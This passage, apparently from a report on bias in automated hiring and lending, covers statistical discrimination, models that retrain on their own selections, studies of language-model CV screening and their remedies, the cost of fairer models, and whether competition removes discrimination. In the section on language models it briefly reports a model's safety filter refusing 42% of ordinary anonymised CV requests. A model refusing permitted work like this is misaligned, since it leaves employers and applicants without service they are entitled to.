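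The firm's personnel files showed that Black and white workers stayed for about the same length of time, but the median manager in the sample made only seven hires and relied on those hires. Lepage expects large employers with central personnel departments to learn faster than small ones, but a large firm where each manager hires separately may learn no faster.

### Three employers that make the same decision

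A manager who avoids Black applicants because of a mistaken belief that they are more likely to leave early is practising inaccurate statistical discrimination. Ruzzier and Woo (2023), in *Discrimination with inaccurate beliefs and confirmation bias*, note that most theories of statistical discrimination assume employers' beliefs are accurate, and that economists have only recently paid much attention to mistaken ones. One difficulty is that accurate and inaccurate discrimination can look exactly alike to an outside observer.

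In the earlier example, the score has a reliability of 0.8, the bar is an estimated productivity of 70, and group A has a mean of 60. An applicant from group B scores 74, which would be enough for someone from A. Three employers each reject this applicant for a different reason.

| Reason for rejection | B's mean, as the employer believes | B's true mean | Value the employer puts on the applicant | Applicant's true expected productivity |
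|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 50 | 50 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Inaccurate belief | 50 | 60 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Dislike of B, worth 2 points | 60 | 60 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

Anyone who sees only the applications and decisions cannot tell these employers apart. Economists call this an identification problem, the subject of a 2025 paper by Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope. The difference matters for the correction condition because lowering the bar for B would lose the first employer money, making V negative, and earn the second money, making V positive. The third would also make more profit, but might not think it worth lowering the bar.

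Becker's test of bias at the margin compares the productivity of the last person hired from each group. All three employers require a score of 75 from B and 72.5 from A. If the employer's belief is accurate, the last hire from each group has an expected productivity of 70. If the employer is mistaken or prejudiced, the last hire from B has an expected productivity of 72. The test can show that an employer is losing profit, but not whether the cause is a mistake or dislike. To separate those, a researcher could ask the employer what it believes, or give it the correct figures and see whether its decisions change.

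Becker's test requires enough borderline hires from B and an unbiased record of their performance. An employer that has stopped hiring from B has neither.

### Systems that train on their own choices

Benson and Lepage suggest that hiring algorithms could reduce the problem by drawing on the experience of many managers. A system trained on thousands of hires would not stop recommending people from a group because one of them left early. But its developer, like a manager, has no outcomes for rejected applicants. If the developer retrains the system on the results of the people it selected, its early mistakes can last.

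Li and colleagues studied this with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs. The researchers trained a standard model on interview outcomes from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would be offered a job and accept it. They then had it select from the 2018 and early 2019 applicants in batches of 100, retraining it after each batch on the results of its own choices.

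The standard model always picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. Li and colleagues compared it with a model that also explores, meaning that it sometimes selects people because the result will be informative. This second model adds a bonus to the prediction:

score = predicted chance of success + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is greater for applicants whose combination of features is rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has a predicted chance of 10% with an uncertainty of 5 points. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model scores them at 15.9 and 19.8, so it ranks the second higher. If the second applicant fails, the model has more data on similar people and gives the next one a smaller uncertainty bonus.

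The last row of the table follows from the one above it.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected who would take a job at the firm | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviews needed for 100 hires | 1,000 | 313 | 370 |

Both models chose much better than the recruiters did by the firm's own measure, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those selected. The exploring model selected Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about 13% of the pool, at a higher rate than other applicants.

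At these rates, a firm using the exploring model would initially need 57 more interviews for every 100 hires than one using the standard model. Li and colleagues expect the benefits of exploration to outweigh this in the long run, and by the end of the 16 months the two models were about equally good at choosing people. But the estimates were noisy, and neither model showed clear signs of learning. In a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring model detected the change much sooner, because the standard model rarely selected any Black applicants.

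The benefit to minority applicants also depends on what the data show about their quality. When Li and colleagues simulated a decline in that quality, the exploring model drastically reduced the number of minority applicants it selected. The real data did not warrant such a reduction. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those it selected fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than the share among the recruiters' choices.

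Quotas were much less effective at finding people the firm would hire. When Li and colleagues required the standard model to match the racial mix of the applicant pool, only about 10% of its choices would have taken a job. They think this happened because the model had to fill its quota in each small batch, even if that batch contained no strong minority applicants.

Li and colleagues tested the models only on past records, without using them to make real decisions. When a model chose someone the recruiters had not interviewed, the researchers had no result to feed back into it, so they estimated that person's chances from similar applicants who had been interviewed. They also defined success as approval by the firm's own interviewers. If those interviewers underrated Black candidates, a model that explored would learn to do the same. The researchers had performance ratings for too few employees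 to rule this out.

They found no reports of firms using exploration to screen applicants, and say that firms commonly train a model once and leave it unchanged. A manager who has to fill posts this year bears the cost of the extra interviews, but much of the benefit comes later and may go to someone else.

### Language models in a hiring game

A language model can also learn from its own choices without retraining, because when it makes a series of hiring decisions in one conversation, it can use the earlier results in later ones. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. For each vacancy, the player chooses between four applicants, one each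 from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. The aim is to make as many successful hires as possible. Players do not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different types of job. Their index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over four types of job, and 2 if each group works in only one type. Random choices gave 0.25, human players averaged 0.84 and the leading language models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors, although they did better on a standard test for existing stereotypes. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

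The models formed these preferences at least partly during the game. A group that ended up as doctors in one game might end up as janitors in the next, which suggests that the models were reacting to early successes. If the first Tufa doctor did well, the model tended to choose another Tufa the next time it needed a doctor.

This sorting did not lower the models' success rate, which would have been 90% whomever they chose. An operator that looked only at the success rate would have no reason to intervene, and V would be zero, even though one group might be shut out of the best jobs.

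In another version, the groups did differ. For each type of job, one group had a 90% chance of success and the others had 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, the two models tested could name the best group only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help. But the task was very hard, because 40 rounds allow only two or three trials of each of the 16 combinations of group and job type, far too few to distinguish 90% from 75%. Even a player that explored perfectly would have made many mistakes. Still, the models in the main game settled into firm patterns on equally little evidence.

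Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the models' answers more random had little effect, and general appeals to fairness worked only sometimes. In a similar game about resettling refugees, information about each person's age and education reduced the sorting, and information about hair colour and tattoos reduced it less. The most reliable remedy was to include diversity in the goal, after which almost all the models sorted the groups less than random choice would. An operator could do this by adding a sentence to the instructions. But Wu and colleagues warn that this can reduce the total number of successes if the groups really differ in their chances of success.

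### Whether correct information is enough

Employers may keep mistaken beliefs because they lack evidence, but giving them evidence may not be enough to correct those beliefs. The managers Benson and Lepage studied could have drawn some evidence from the experience of nearby colleagues, but did not. Other research suggests that people may also interpret evidence in a way that protects what they already believe.

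Ruzzier and Woo model an employer with confirmation bias, which makes it read each new result as closer to its existing belief than it really is. After many years of observing a worker, its average estimate approaches

(h × first belief + k × true productivity) / (h + k),

where h measures how certain the employer was at the start and k how informative one period's output is. Suppose the employer begins with an estimate of 50 for a worker whose true productivity is 60, and h and k are equal. Its estimate will settle at 55 on average, however long the worker stays. An employer without the bias would eventually reach 60. In this model, hiring more people from the group would correct only part of the mistake.

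*Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (Rackstraw, 2022) tests how employers respond to evidence about race. In the experiment, people acting as employers made wage offers to workers who had taken a maths test. According to the pre-registration, *Inaccurate Beliefs & Bias-Motivated Updating* (Rackstraw, 2022), the employers saw eight anonymous CVs that gave details such as education, age and either race or gender. They then saw the average score of a small random sample from each group, which could be higher or lower than the group's true average, and made offers to eight more workers. A separate test measured their implicit bias, meaning automatic associations they may not be aware of.

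Employers with a stronger implicit bias against Black workers revised their beliefs more when the figures exaggerated the racial gap than when the figures narrowed or reversed it. Employers saw randomly assigned figures, so the quality of the evidence does not explain the difference. But an employer might distrust a surprising number from a small sample, and the experiment's main comparison does not show how people would respond to a precise figure from a source they trusted. The pre-registration cites an earlier hiring experiment that comes closer to testing this. Some participants received correct information about a group but did not fully give up their mistaken belief, so they kept discriminating.

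Retraining a screening system on better data will change its predictions, but somebody has to decide to collect the data and retrain the system. That person may doubt a report that the rejected applicants were good because it contradicts what they already believe.

### Finding out whether a correction would pay

An operator can calculate an adverse impact ratio from its applications and decisions alone, but it cannot tell whether V is positive without knowing how the people it rejected would have performed.

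Firms sometimes already have evidence of how some of the applicants they reject would have done. The firm that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the more lenient recruiters approved interviews for some applicants whom strict ones would have rejected. The strict recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to get jobs, which suggests that these recruiters were not weeding out weaker candidates. The firm could have interviewed more of these borderline applicants without lowering the share of interviewees who got jobs.

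Among borderline applicants, about 8.5% of those the exploring model rated highly later got jobs, compared with 6.3% of those it rated poorly. The highly rated applicants were also somewhat more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Both differences are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that interviewing more minority candidates would have meant accepting weaker ones.

This method depends on recruiters making different decisions about similar applicants. If a firm replaces all its recruiters with one system and one threshold, similar applicants get the same decision, and nobody sees how the rejected ones would have done in the job.

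Without such variation, the operator has to accept some people it would normally reject. In the example of the three employers, suppose the second one hires 100 applicants from B who scored 74, and each point of productivity is worth $1,000. If B's mean really is 50, as the employer believes, these hires will fall short of the bar by 0.8 points on average, and the trial will cost $80,000. If B's mean is 60, they will exceed it by 1.2 points on average, and the trial will earn $120,000, plus what the employer gains from hiring such people in future.

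A trial of this size would settle the question, provided the employer can measure productivity well. If productivity within each group has a standard deviation of 10, as before, productivity among people with the same score has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The average of 100 hires would then be accurate to within about 0.9 points, which is enough to distinguish 69.2 from 71.2. With five hires, the margin would be four points, so the employer would learn almost nothing. But an employer that is sure B's mean is 50 expects to lose $80,000 on the larger trial, so it has no reason to run it and find out that it is wrong.

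## What correction costs in accuracy, speed and money

Even after an operator has measured a disparity and found its cause, correcting it can lower V, the value of the operator's decisions, because the corrected system may predict less accurately or handle fewer cases. Correction also adds to C, because engineers have to build the new model, and testers and lawyers have to approve it. A correction that helps one group can harm another, and checking for that harm adds further to C. If the new model misclassifies people whom the old one classified correctly, V falls, and some of the legal risk that the operator hoped to remove may return.

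### Adding a second goal

Once a developer has tuned a model until no change makes it more accurate, any change made for another reason, such as reducing a disparity, will lower accuracy or leave it the same. But the first steps away from the most accurate model lower accuracy very little, and each later step lowers it more.

In the earlier example, the two groups are equally able, but B's scores are noisier, and the employer requires an estimated productivity of 70. The table shows what the employer loses by lowering this requirement for B if the groups are equal in size.

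| Bar for group B | Adverse impact ratio | Fall in the employer's total gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 68.9 | 0.80 | 1.9% |
| 67.9 | 1.00 | 7.0% |

Reaching the four-fifths threshold costs about a quarter as much as reaching equal rates. The first extra hires fall just short of 70, so the employer loses almost nothing on them, while the last fall about two points short. An operator that can show full equality is too expensive has not shown that a partial correction is. (An employer that could not lawfully set separate bars would have to change its model or its test instead, which would probably cost more.)

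This argument assumes that the operator starts with the best possible model. If a developer plotted every model it could build by accuracy and disparity, the models with the lowest disparity at each level of accuracy would form a line called the Pareto frontier. A developer whose model is on that line can reduce the disparity only by giving up accuracy, but one whose model is off the line can reduce it without losing accuracy.

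Finding the frontier used to require training many full-sized models. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) derived a formula that estimates a large model's frontier from as few as seven small models. The user needs a sample of the data and the approximate sizes of the large model and its training set. They designed the method for people who sue over a model, but a developer could use it to check whether a correction is likely to reduce accuracy. So far they have tested it only on synthetic data.

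### Models that are equally accurate but not equally fair

Developers can often choose among many models that are about equally accurate but differ in other ways, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for a job, and half of each group are suitable. One model wrongly accepts ten unsuitable people from A and wrongly rejects ten suitable people from B. A second model also makes 20 mistakes, but wrongly accepts five people and wrongly rejects five in each group. Both models classify 80 applicants correctly and accept 50. But the first accepts 35 people from A and 15 from B, so B's acceptance rate is 0.43 times A's, while the second accepts 25 from each group.

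Training involves random choices, such as which records the trainer uses and in what order, so a developer that runs the same procedure twice gets two different models. The developer can train a batch, discard any that are too inaccurate and keep the one with the smallest disparity. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied how long this search should go on. They trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, using three common methods. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20% between the highest and lowest models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Choosing the fairest model usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was one method applied to the mortgage data, where accuracy fell by about 5%.

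A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a reason to stop. Hays and colleagues propose that it stop when the expected benefit of another model no longer covers the cost of training it. The firm cannot know that benefit exactly, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the fairest so far is at most

1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

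and this limit holds throughout the search with 95% confidence. Multiplying it by the smallest gap found so far gives the most that the firm can expect to gain from one more model. The table assumes that this gap is 10 percentage points.

| Models trained | Upper limit on the chance that the next is fairer | Upper limit on the expected reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
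| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 4.1% | 0.41 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

The limit is cautious because it allows for the possibility that any fairer model would eliminate the gap. In the tests, the true expected gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models.

This caution can be expensive. Suppose each model costs $100 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000. The rule would let the firm stop only after nearly 1,000 models, when it had spent almost $100,000 on a gap worth only $10,000 to remove. Hays and colleagues offer tighter limits for firms willing to assume more about their models.

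The expense matters less when models are cheap to train. Hays and colleagues put their computing cost at about $165 in total, or $0.00004 per model, so 60 models would cost less than a cent. But their models were small and trained on samples of 3,000 records, while a commercial lender may have millions. Larger datasets make training more expensive and probably make the models more alike, so a search would gain less. The fairest model in a batch may also have done well partly by chance on the test data, so the operator should expect a somewhat larger disparity in use.

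US authorities have not settled how much a firm must spend to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In 2020 the housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to do so. In 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule an alternative out.

### Testing and approval

Computing is therefore likely to be a small part of C. Staff have to check the new model's accuracy, document it, connect it to other systems and test it for bias, and the employer may need new evidence that the model is job-related. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that traditional bias audits are too expensive to repeat whenever a firm retrains its model, because people have to write dozens of matched CVs for each type of job. They propose using language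 models to write the CVs instead. ManpowerGroup has an interest in cheap audits, but the paper's explanation of why manual audits are slow is plausible.

An operator can avoid much of this cost by searching for a fairer model during an update it already planned. Suppose that approving a new model takes 400 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $60,000. A special release to correct a disparity would cost the full amount. In a planned update, the operator pays for the approval anyway, so the correction adds only the cost of the search. Upstart agreed to do its searches during planned updates.

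### Language models that read CVs

An employer that screens CVs with a general-purpose language model usually cannot retrain the model, but the employer can rewrite the instructions, remove information from the CVs or switch to another model. Researchers have begun to measure what each option achieves.

Racial bias in language models' hiring decisions has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications identical except for the name, with 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a 1.6-point gap among human employers. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. OpenAI's later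 models went from a small preference for Black names to no clear preference. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected, creating a new disparity, and then improved their methods.

More recent models do better still in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic effect the study measured. The models usually recognised an obvious bias test, but the study also disguised some tests by mixing applications of different quality.

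These tests used short, plain instructions, but real employers may not. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with models that showed little bias when told not to discriminate. Adding details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the instructions still warned against bias. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter reading them would not have noticed the bias. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason for an employer to test a model with its own instructions, since a model that shows little bias on a simple test may still show it in use.

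Asking a model to be fair costs almost nothing but often achieves little. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese CVs under male and female names. On a ten-point scale, the CVs scored 0.16 points higher on average under female names. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. But when a privacy filter replaced the names, GPT-4o's safety filter refused 42% of the requests. Other models might not do this, but an employer using GPT-4o would have to send those applications to a person or pay to switch models.

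Removing names from CVs does not remove all the information about applicants' backgrounds. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models recovered applicants' backgrounds from the prose of 620 test CVs at an overall rate of 0.757, although all the CVs listed the same languages. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs designed for Singapore. CVs with details associated with Chinese and white men did better than those with details associated with Malay and Indian women, a disparity that an employer would miss if it checked only for bias against women or Black Americans. Asking the models to give reasons did not reliably reduce the bias and made it worse in some of them.

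Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that represents race by comparing its average on text about Black people with its average on text about white people. While the model processed a CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages were 3 and −1, for example, every applicant would get a value of 1. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all.

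This edit lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in subjects such as law and physics, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. It changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%. But MMLU does not measure how well a model chooses employees, so the effect on V remains unknown. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the developer of a closed model has but an employer renting it does not.

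Employers should be able to remove some of the bias without losing accuracy. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of CVs. When one candidate was clearly better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate 96% of the time. When the candidates were equally qualified, models often chose one anyway, and chose some demographic groups more often than others. An employer that picked at random between equally qualified candidates would remove that disparity without hiring anyone less qualified.

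### More applications to read

Employers use these systems largely because they receive so many applications. British employers get an average of 140 for each graduate vacancy, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026). Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* calls this the highest level in two decades. HRreview's *Graduate job applications hit record high* reported a 59% rise in one year, with more than 1.2 million applications for about 17,000 posts, or about 71 per post. The figure of 140 is probably higher because it is an average across employers, which gives a small firm with many applicants per vacancy as much weight as a large one.

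AI probably explains part of the increase, because it makes applications quicker to write. Twelve research funders saw a similar rise, receiving 57% more grant applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). But graduate hiring also fell, and people who struggle to find a job tend to apply for more jobs.

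Employers may also learn less from applications written with AI. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. Employers there would pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models arrived, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

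In the model of statistical discrimination, a less informative application is a less reliable score, so employers have more reason to rely on group averages. They may also rely more on qualifications and work history. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows that this becomes the best policy when applicants differ widely in how well they can polish an application. Qian and Yu suggest keeping a second route for some people with weaker credentials. Without one, relying more on credentials could increase disparities between groups with unequal access to education. Language models may add to these disparities. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models still showed bias by educational background after their bias by race and gender had diminished.

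An applicant's choice of AI can also affect their score. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 11 models write cover letters and nine of them score the results. The scoring models favoured letters from some models over others, and tended to mark down those from small models that people can run free on a laptop. The preference was much weaker when the scoring models also saw the CV. Even then, in the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. An employer that adopts a language model to reduce one disparity could therefore introduce another, between applicants who pay for a good writing tool and those who do not.

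Most published figures for the time that automated screening saves come from companies that sell it, but the saving can be roughly estimated. An employer with 100 vacancies and 140 applications for each has 14,000 to read. At three minutes each and £20 an hour, reading them takes 700 hours and costs £14,000, or £140 per vacancy. If a corrected system refused to assess 42% of the applications, as GPT-4o did in the Japanese test, people would have to read 5,880 of them, at a cost of £5,880. That would cancel a large part of the saving, but few large employers would find it ruinous.

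Better choices about whom to interview can save more. With the standard model in Li and colleagues' study, the firm would have needed 687 fewer interviews per 100 hires than with its recruiters' choices. If each interview takes two hours of staff time, that is 1,374 hours saved.

### Would people do worse?

An operator accused of using a biased system can reply that human recruiters are biased too and often choose badly, and there is good evidence for this. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a 2020 paper by the economist Bo Cowgill, describes an experiment in which an algorithm randomly overrode experienced recruiters' decisions about which software engineers to interview. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been selected. Candidates whom only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those whom both the algorithm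 and the recruiters chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined the company were more productive.

The algorithm also increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. Recruiters deferred to its ratings when they saw them. Cowgill found no group of candidates whom the recruiters judged better than the algorithm did.

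*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines an American retailer that introduced a computerised job test in 1,363 stores around 2000. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the test had no measurable effect on how many of them the stores hired, and the typical new employee stayed at least 10% longer. Before the test, the stores' informal hiring had probably already reflected much of the difference it measured.

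*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined job tests at 15 firms with low-skilled service jobs. Employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the tests, and managers who overruled the test results more often made worse hires. This suggests that letting managers overrule a screening system is an unreliable way to correct it. But the study measured how long people stayed, so it does not show whether the managers discriminated by race or sex.

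Software does not always improve on the people it learned from. In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a stronger candidate from a group they dislike and a weaker one from a group they prefer. Everyone without a job offer is recorded as a failure, including people who were never interviewed. If the stronger candidates pass 60% of their interviews and the weaker ones 40%, a recruiter who picks the stronger candidate a share q of the time produces recorded success rates of 0.6q for the stronger group and 0.4(1 − q) for the weaker one. Software trained on these records ranks the stronger group higher only if q is above 40%. With pass rates of 90% and 10%, q would only have to be above 10%.

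Software can detect recruiters' mistakes, especially large ones, when the recruiters are inconsistent, but it can learn almost nothing from consistent prejudice. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019) advises regulators to look for bias in software where human decisions were biased but consistent. An operator cannot assume that its software outperforms its recruiters just because software did so elsewhere. Amsterdam tested its welfare model against its caseworkers and found no clear improvement.

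If software is better than people, that is a reason to use software, but not to keep the present model when a corrected one is available. In Li and colleagues' study, the exploring model selected far more Black and Hispanic candidates than the standard model and kept about 92% of the standard model's saving in interviews. Both models were much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, so a comparison with recruiters cannot justify choosing the standard model over the exploring one. That comparison can also hide a new problem, since the standard model selected a much smaller share of Black and Hispanic candidates than the recruiters did.

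Comparing a screening system with recruiters leaves out the best corrected version the operator could build and what it would cost. The British benefits department's comparison with random checks leaves out the same things.

How the software compares with human recruiters matters more when a critic wants the operator to switch it off, or when a correction will take months. An operator can reasonably keep the old model running while it builds a new one if unaided recruiters would make worse and more biased decisions in the meantime. This reason does not justify delay by an operator that has no plans to build a new model.

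## Whether competition removes biased screening

If a firm keeps a biased system that turns away good employees or reliable borrowers, a rival that has corrected its own system can hire or lend to them and earn the profit. Economists have argued since the 1950s that this competition should gradually remove discrimination without help from the law, and they have tested the argument on banks, factories and new firms.

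### Becker's argument

Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition works against employers who dislike hiring members of some group. Suppose every worker produces $50,000 of goods a year, but men earn $48,000 and women $42,000 because many employers prefer men. An employer with 100 male workers has $200,000 left after paying them, while one with 100 female workers has $800,000. The second employer can expand or undercut the first. As unprejudiced employers grow, they compete for women and push up women's pay. The price of the goods also falls, until an employer that pays extra for men cannot cover its costs. Kenneth Arrow concluded that in the long run only the least discriminatory firms survive.

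Competition removes discrimination only under certain conditions. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, point out that Becker specified these conditions carefully and that people who cite him often gloss over them. An unprejudiced employer must be able to enter the market and grow without becoming less efficient. If nobody can enter, an unprejudiced buyer may still take over a discriminating firm, because it is worth more to an owner who will run it for profit.

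A takeover may not happen if the owner enjoys employing men rather than dislikes employing women. That owner values the firm at its profit plus the enjoyment, so a buyer who wants only the profit will not offer enough.

For competition to remove biased screening, rivals must also be able to tell that the rejected workers are productive. Becker assumes employers know this, but real employers have only an application and perhaps a score. Finally, the bias must cost the firm money. In Becker's model, a firm that goes along with its customers' prejudice earns no less than other firms, because prices and wages adjust equally to that prejudice.

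### Which biases cost the operator money

A mistaken belief about a group costs an employer money, as a dislike of the group does, but the cost can be small. In the earlier example of three employers, the one that underestimates group B's mean productivity hires 9.0% of applicants from B, although hiring 13.2% would earn it the most. The applicants it misses are only slightly better than the worst it would want to hire, so its total gain from hiring falls by just 3.4% if the groups are equal in size, and by 0.7% if B makes up a tenth of the applicants. A mistake that eliminates about a third of group B's jobs may therefore barely show in the employer's accounts, and a rival that avoids it gains only a slight advantage.

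Accurate statistical discrimination costs employers nothing, so competition gives them no reason to stop. Competition also cannot end the training trap that Coate and Loury described, because no single employer can profit by leaving it.

When a biased system benefits its operator and harms other people, competition can make it harder to correct. The fairer model that Upstart's monitor preferred would have cut funders' expected profit by an estimated 3.6%. If two lending platforms each offered investors a return of 8%, and one adopted a model that cut its return by that proportion, its return would fall to 7.7%. Investors who cared only about returns would move their money to the other platform. A lender with no close rivals could accept the loss. Competition removes the protected profits that let a prejudiced owner indulge a prejudice, but a conscientious owner could have used those profits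 to pay for fairness.

### Tests on banks, factories and new firms

Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited American banks' entry into new markets, which shielded existing banks from competition. States gradually lifted these limits over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by about 3%. If women had earned 70 cents for every dollar men earned before, they would have earned about 77 cents after. The protected banks had apparently shared their extra profits mainly with men. But the gap narrowed because men's wages fell more, which does not show that banks began to hire people they would previously have rejected.

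Imports offer a similar test. *Competition and Discrimination* (1999) explains that researchers can compare how rising imports affect industries that used to have little competition and industries that were already competitive. Trade may change women's relative pay for reasons unrelated to discrimination, and researchers can estimate that effect from the already competitive industries. They can then attribute any further change in the other industries to competition.

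Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske looked at profits instead of pay. They matched 3,089 American factories to census records of their workers and measured each factory's market power by its share of its industry's output. Among the quarter of factories with the largest shares, those whose workforce was 10 percentage points more female had a profit rate 1.6 percentage points, or about 6%, higher. The other factories showed no clear relationship. This fits Becker's theory, in which some owners give up profit to employ men when competition is weak. Under strong competition, women's pay already matches their productivity, so an employer gains nothing extra by hiring more of them.

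The theory also predicts that those owners' businesses will eventually grow more slowly or be sold. Hellerstein and colleagues followed the factories with the most market power from 1990 to 1995 and found little sign of this. Factories that employed more women did not grow significantly faster, and those that employed fewer were not significantly more likely to change owners. Five years may be too short for the effect to appear.

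New firms have less protection from competition. Weber and Zulehner (2010), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 firms that started up in Austria between 1978 and 2003. They could not observe prejudice directly, so they compared the share of women in each firm's workforce after about a year with the industry average. Firms in the lowest quarter for women's share, relative to their industry, closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle, a large difference when the median firm lasted a little over six years. Firms with unusually many women lasted no longer than those in the middle. The male-dominated firms that survived tended to hire more women over time.

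A firm might employ few women for reasons other than prejudice, such as a lack of female applicants. The pattern was stronger among larger firms, where the share of women depends less on chance. Weber and Zulehner also used changes in the supply of female workers to check whether some hidden feature of the firms explained the result. These estimates were in the same direction, but many were imprecise.

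The pay gap in Austria had been more or less stable for decades despite competition. Weber and Zulehner explain this with a model in which new owners do not know what their prejudice costs them. The most prejudiced owners tend to fail, but others like them keep starting firms.

The most direct evidence comes from New York, where in 2004 researchers sent teams of three young men with matched CVs, one Black, one white and one Latino, to apply for jobs at 170 businesses. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and Black applicants 15%. *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) then traced 139 of these employers in a business directory. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36% of the 33 employers that had treated the Black applicant worse had closed, compared with 17% of the others.

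This result rests on about 12 closures among the 33 employers that had discriminated, compared with about six if they had closed at the lower rate. Pager also classified employers as discriminating based on very few applications to each. The difference remained after she allowed for size, sales and industry, but she warns that employers who hire on a gut feeling may also make poor financial decisions. Discrimination would then be a sign of bad management, not the cause of the closure. Nearly two-thirds of the employers that had discriminated were still in business.

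All these studies concern human employers and test for the kind of discrimination that loses money. They suggest that competition makes such discrimination less common, but slowly, over years or decades. An employer with a biased screening system can reject thousands of people in that time.

### Software whose users cannot see its mistakes

When a biased recruiter turns away good applicants, the recruiter's employer bears the loss. Screening software often comes from a separate developer, whose income depends on whether employers and lenders keep buying it. Applicants are not the developer's customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

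An employer comparing two screening products can see their prices, their speed and how well the people they recommend perform, but not which capable people they reject. Suppose 200 people apply for 10 jobs and 60 of them would do the work well. One product recommends 20 of those 60 and the other recommends 50. The employer may consider the products equally useful because both provide enough good candidates, although the first rejects 40 capable people and the second only 10. Losing a good applicant matters less to an employer when there are more applicants for each job.

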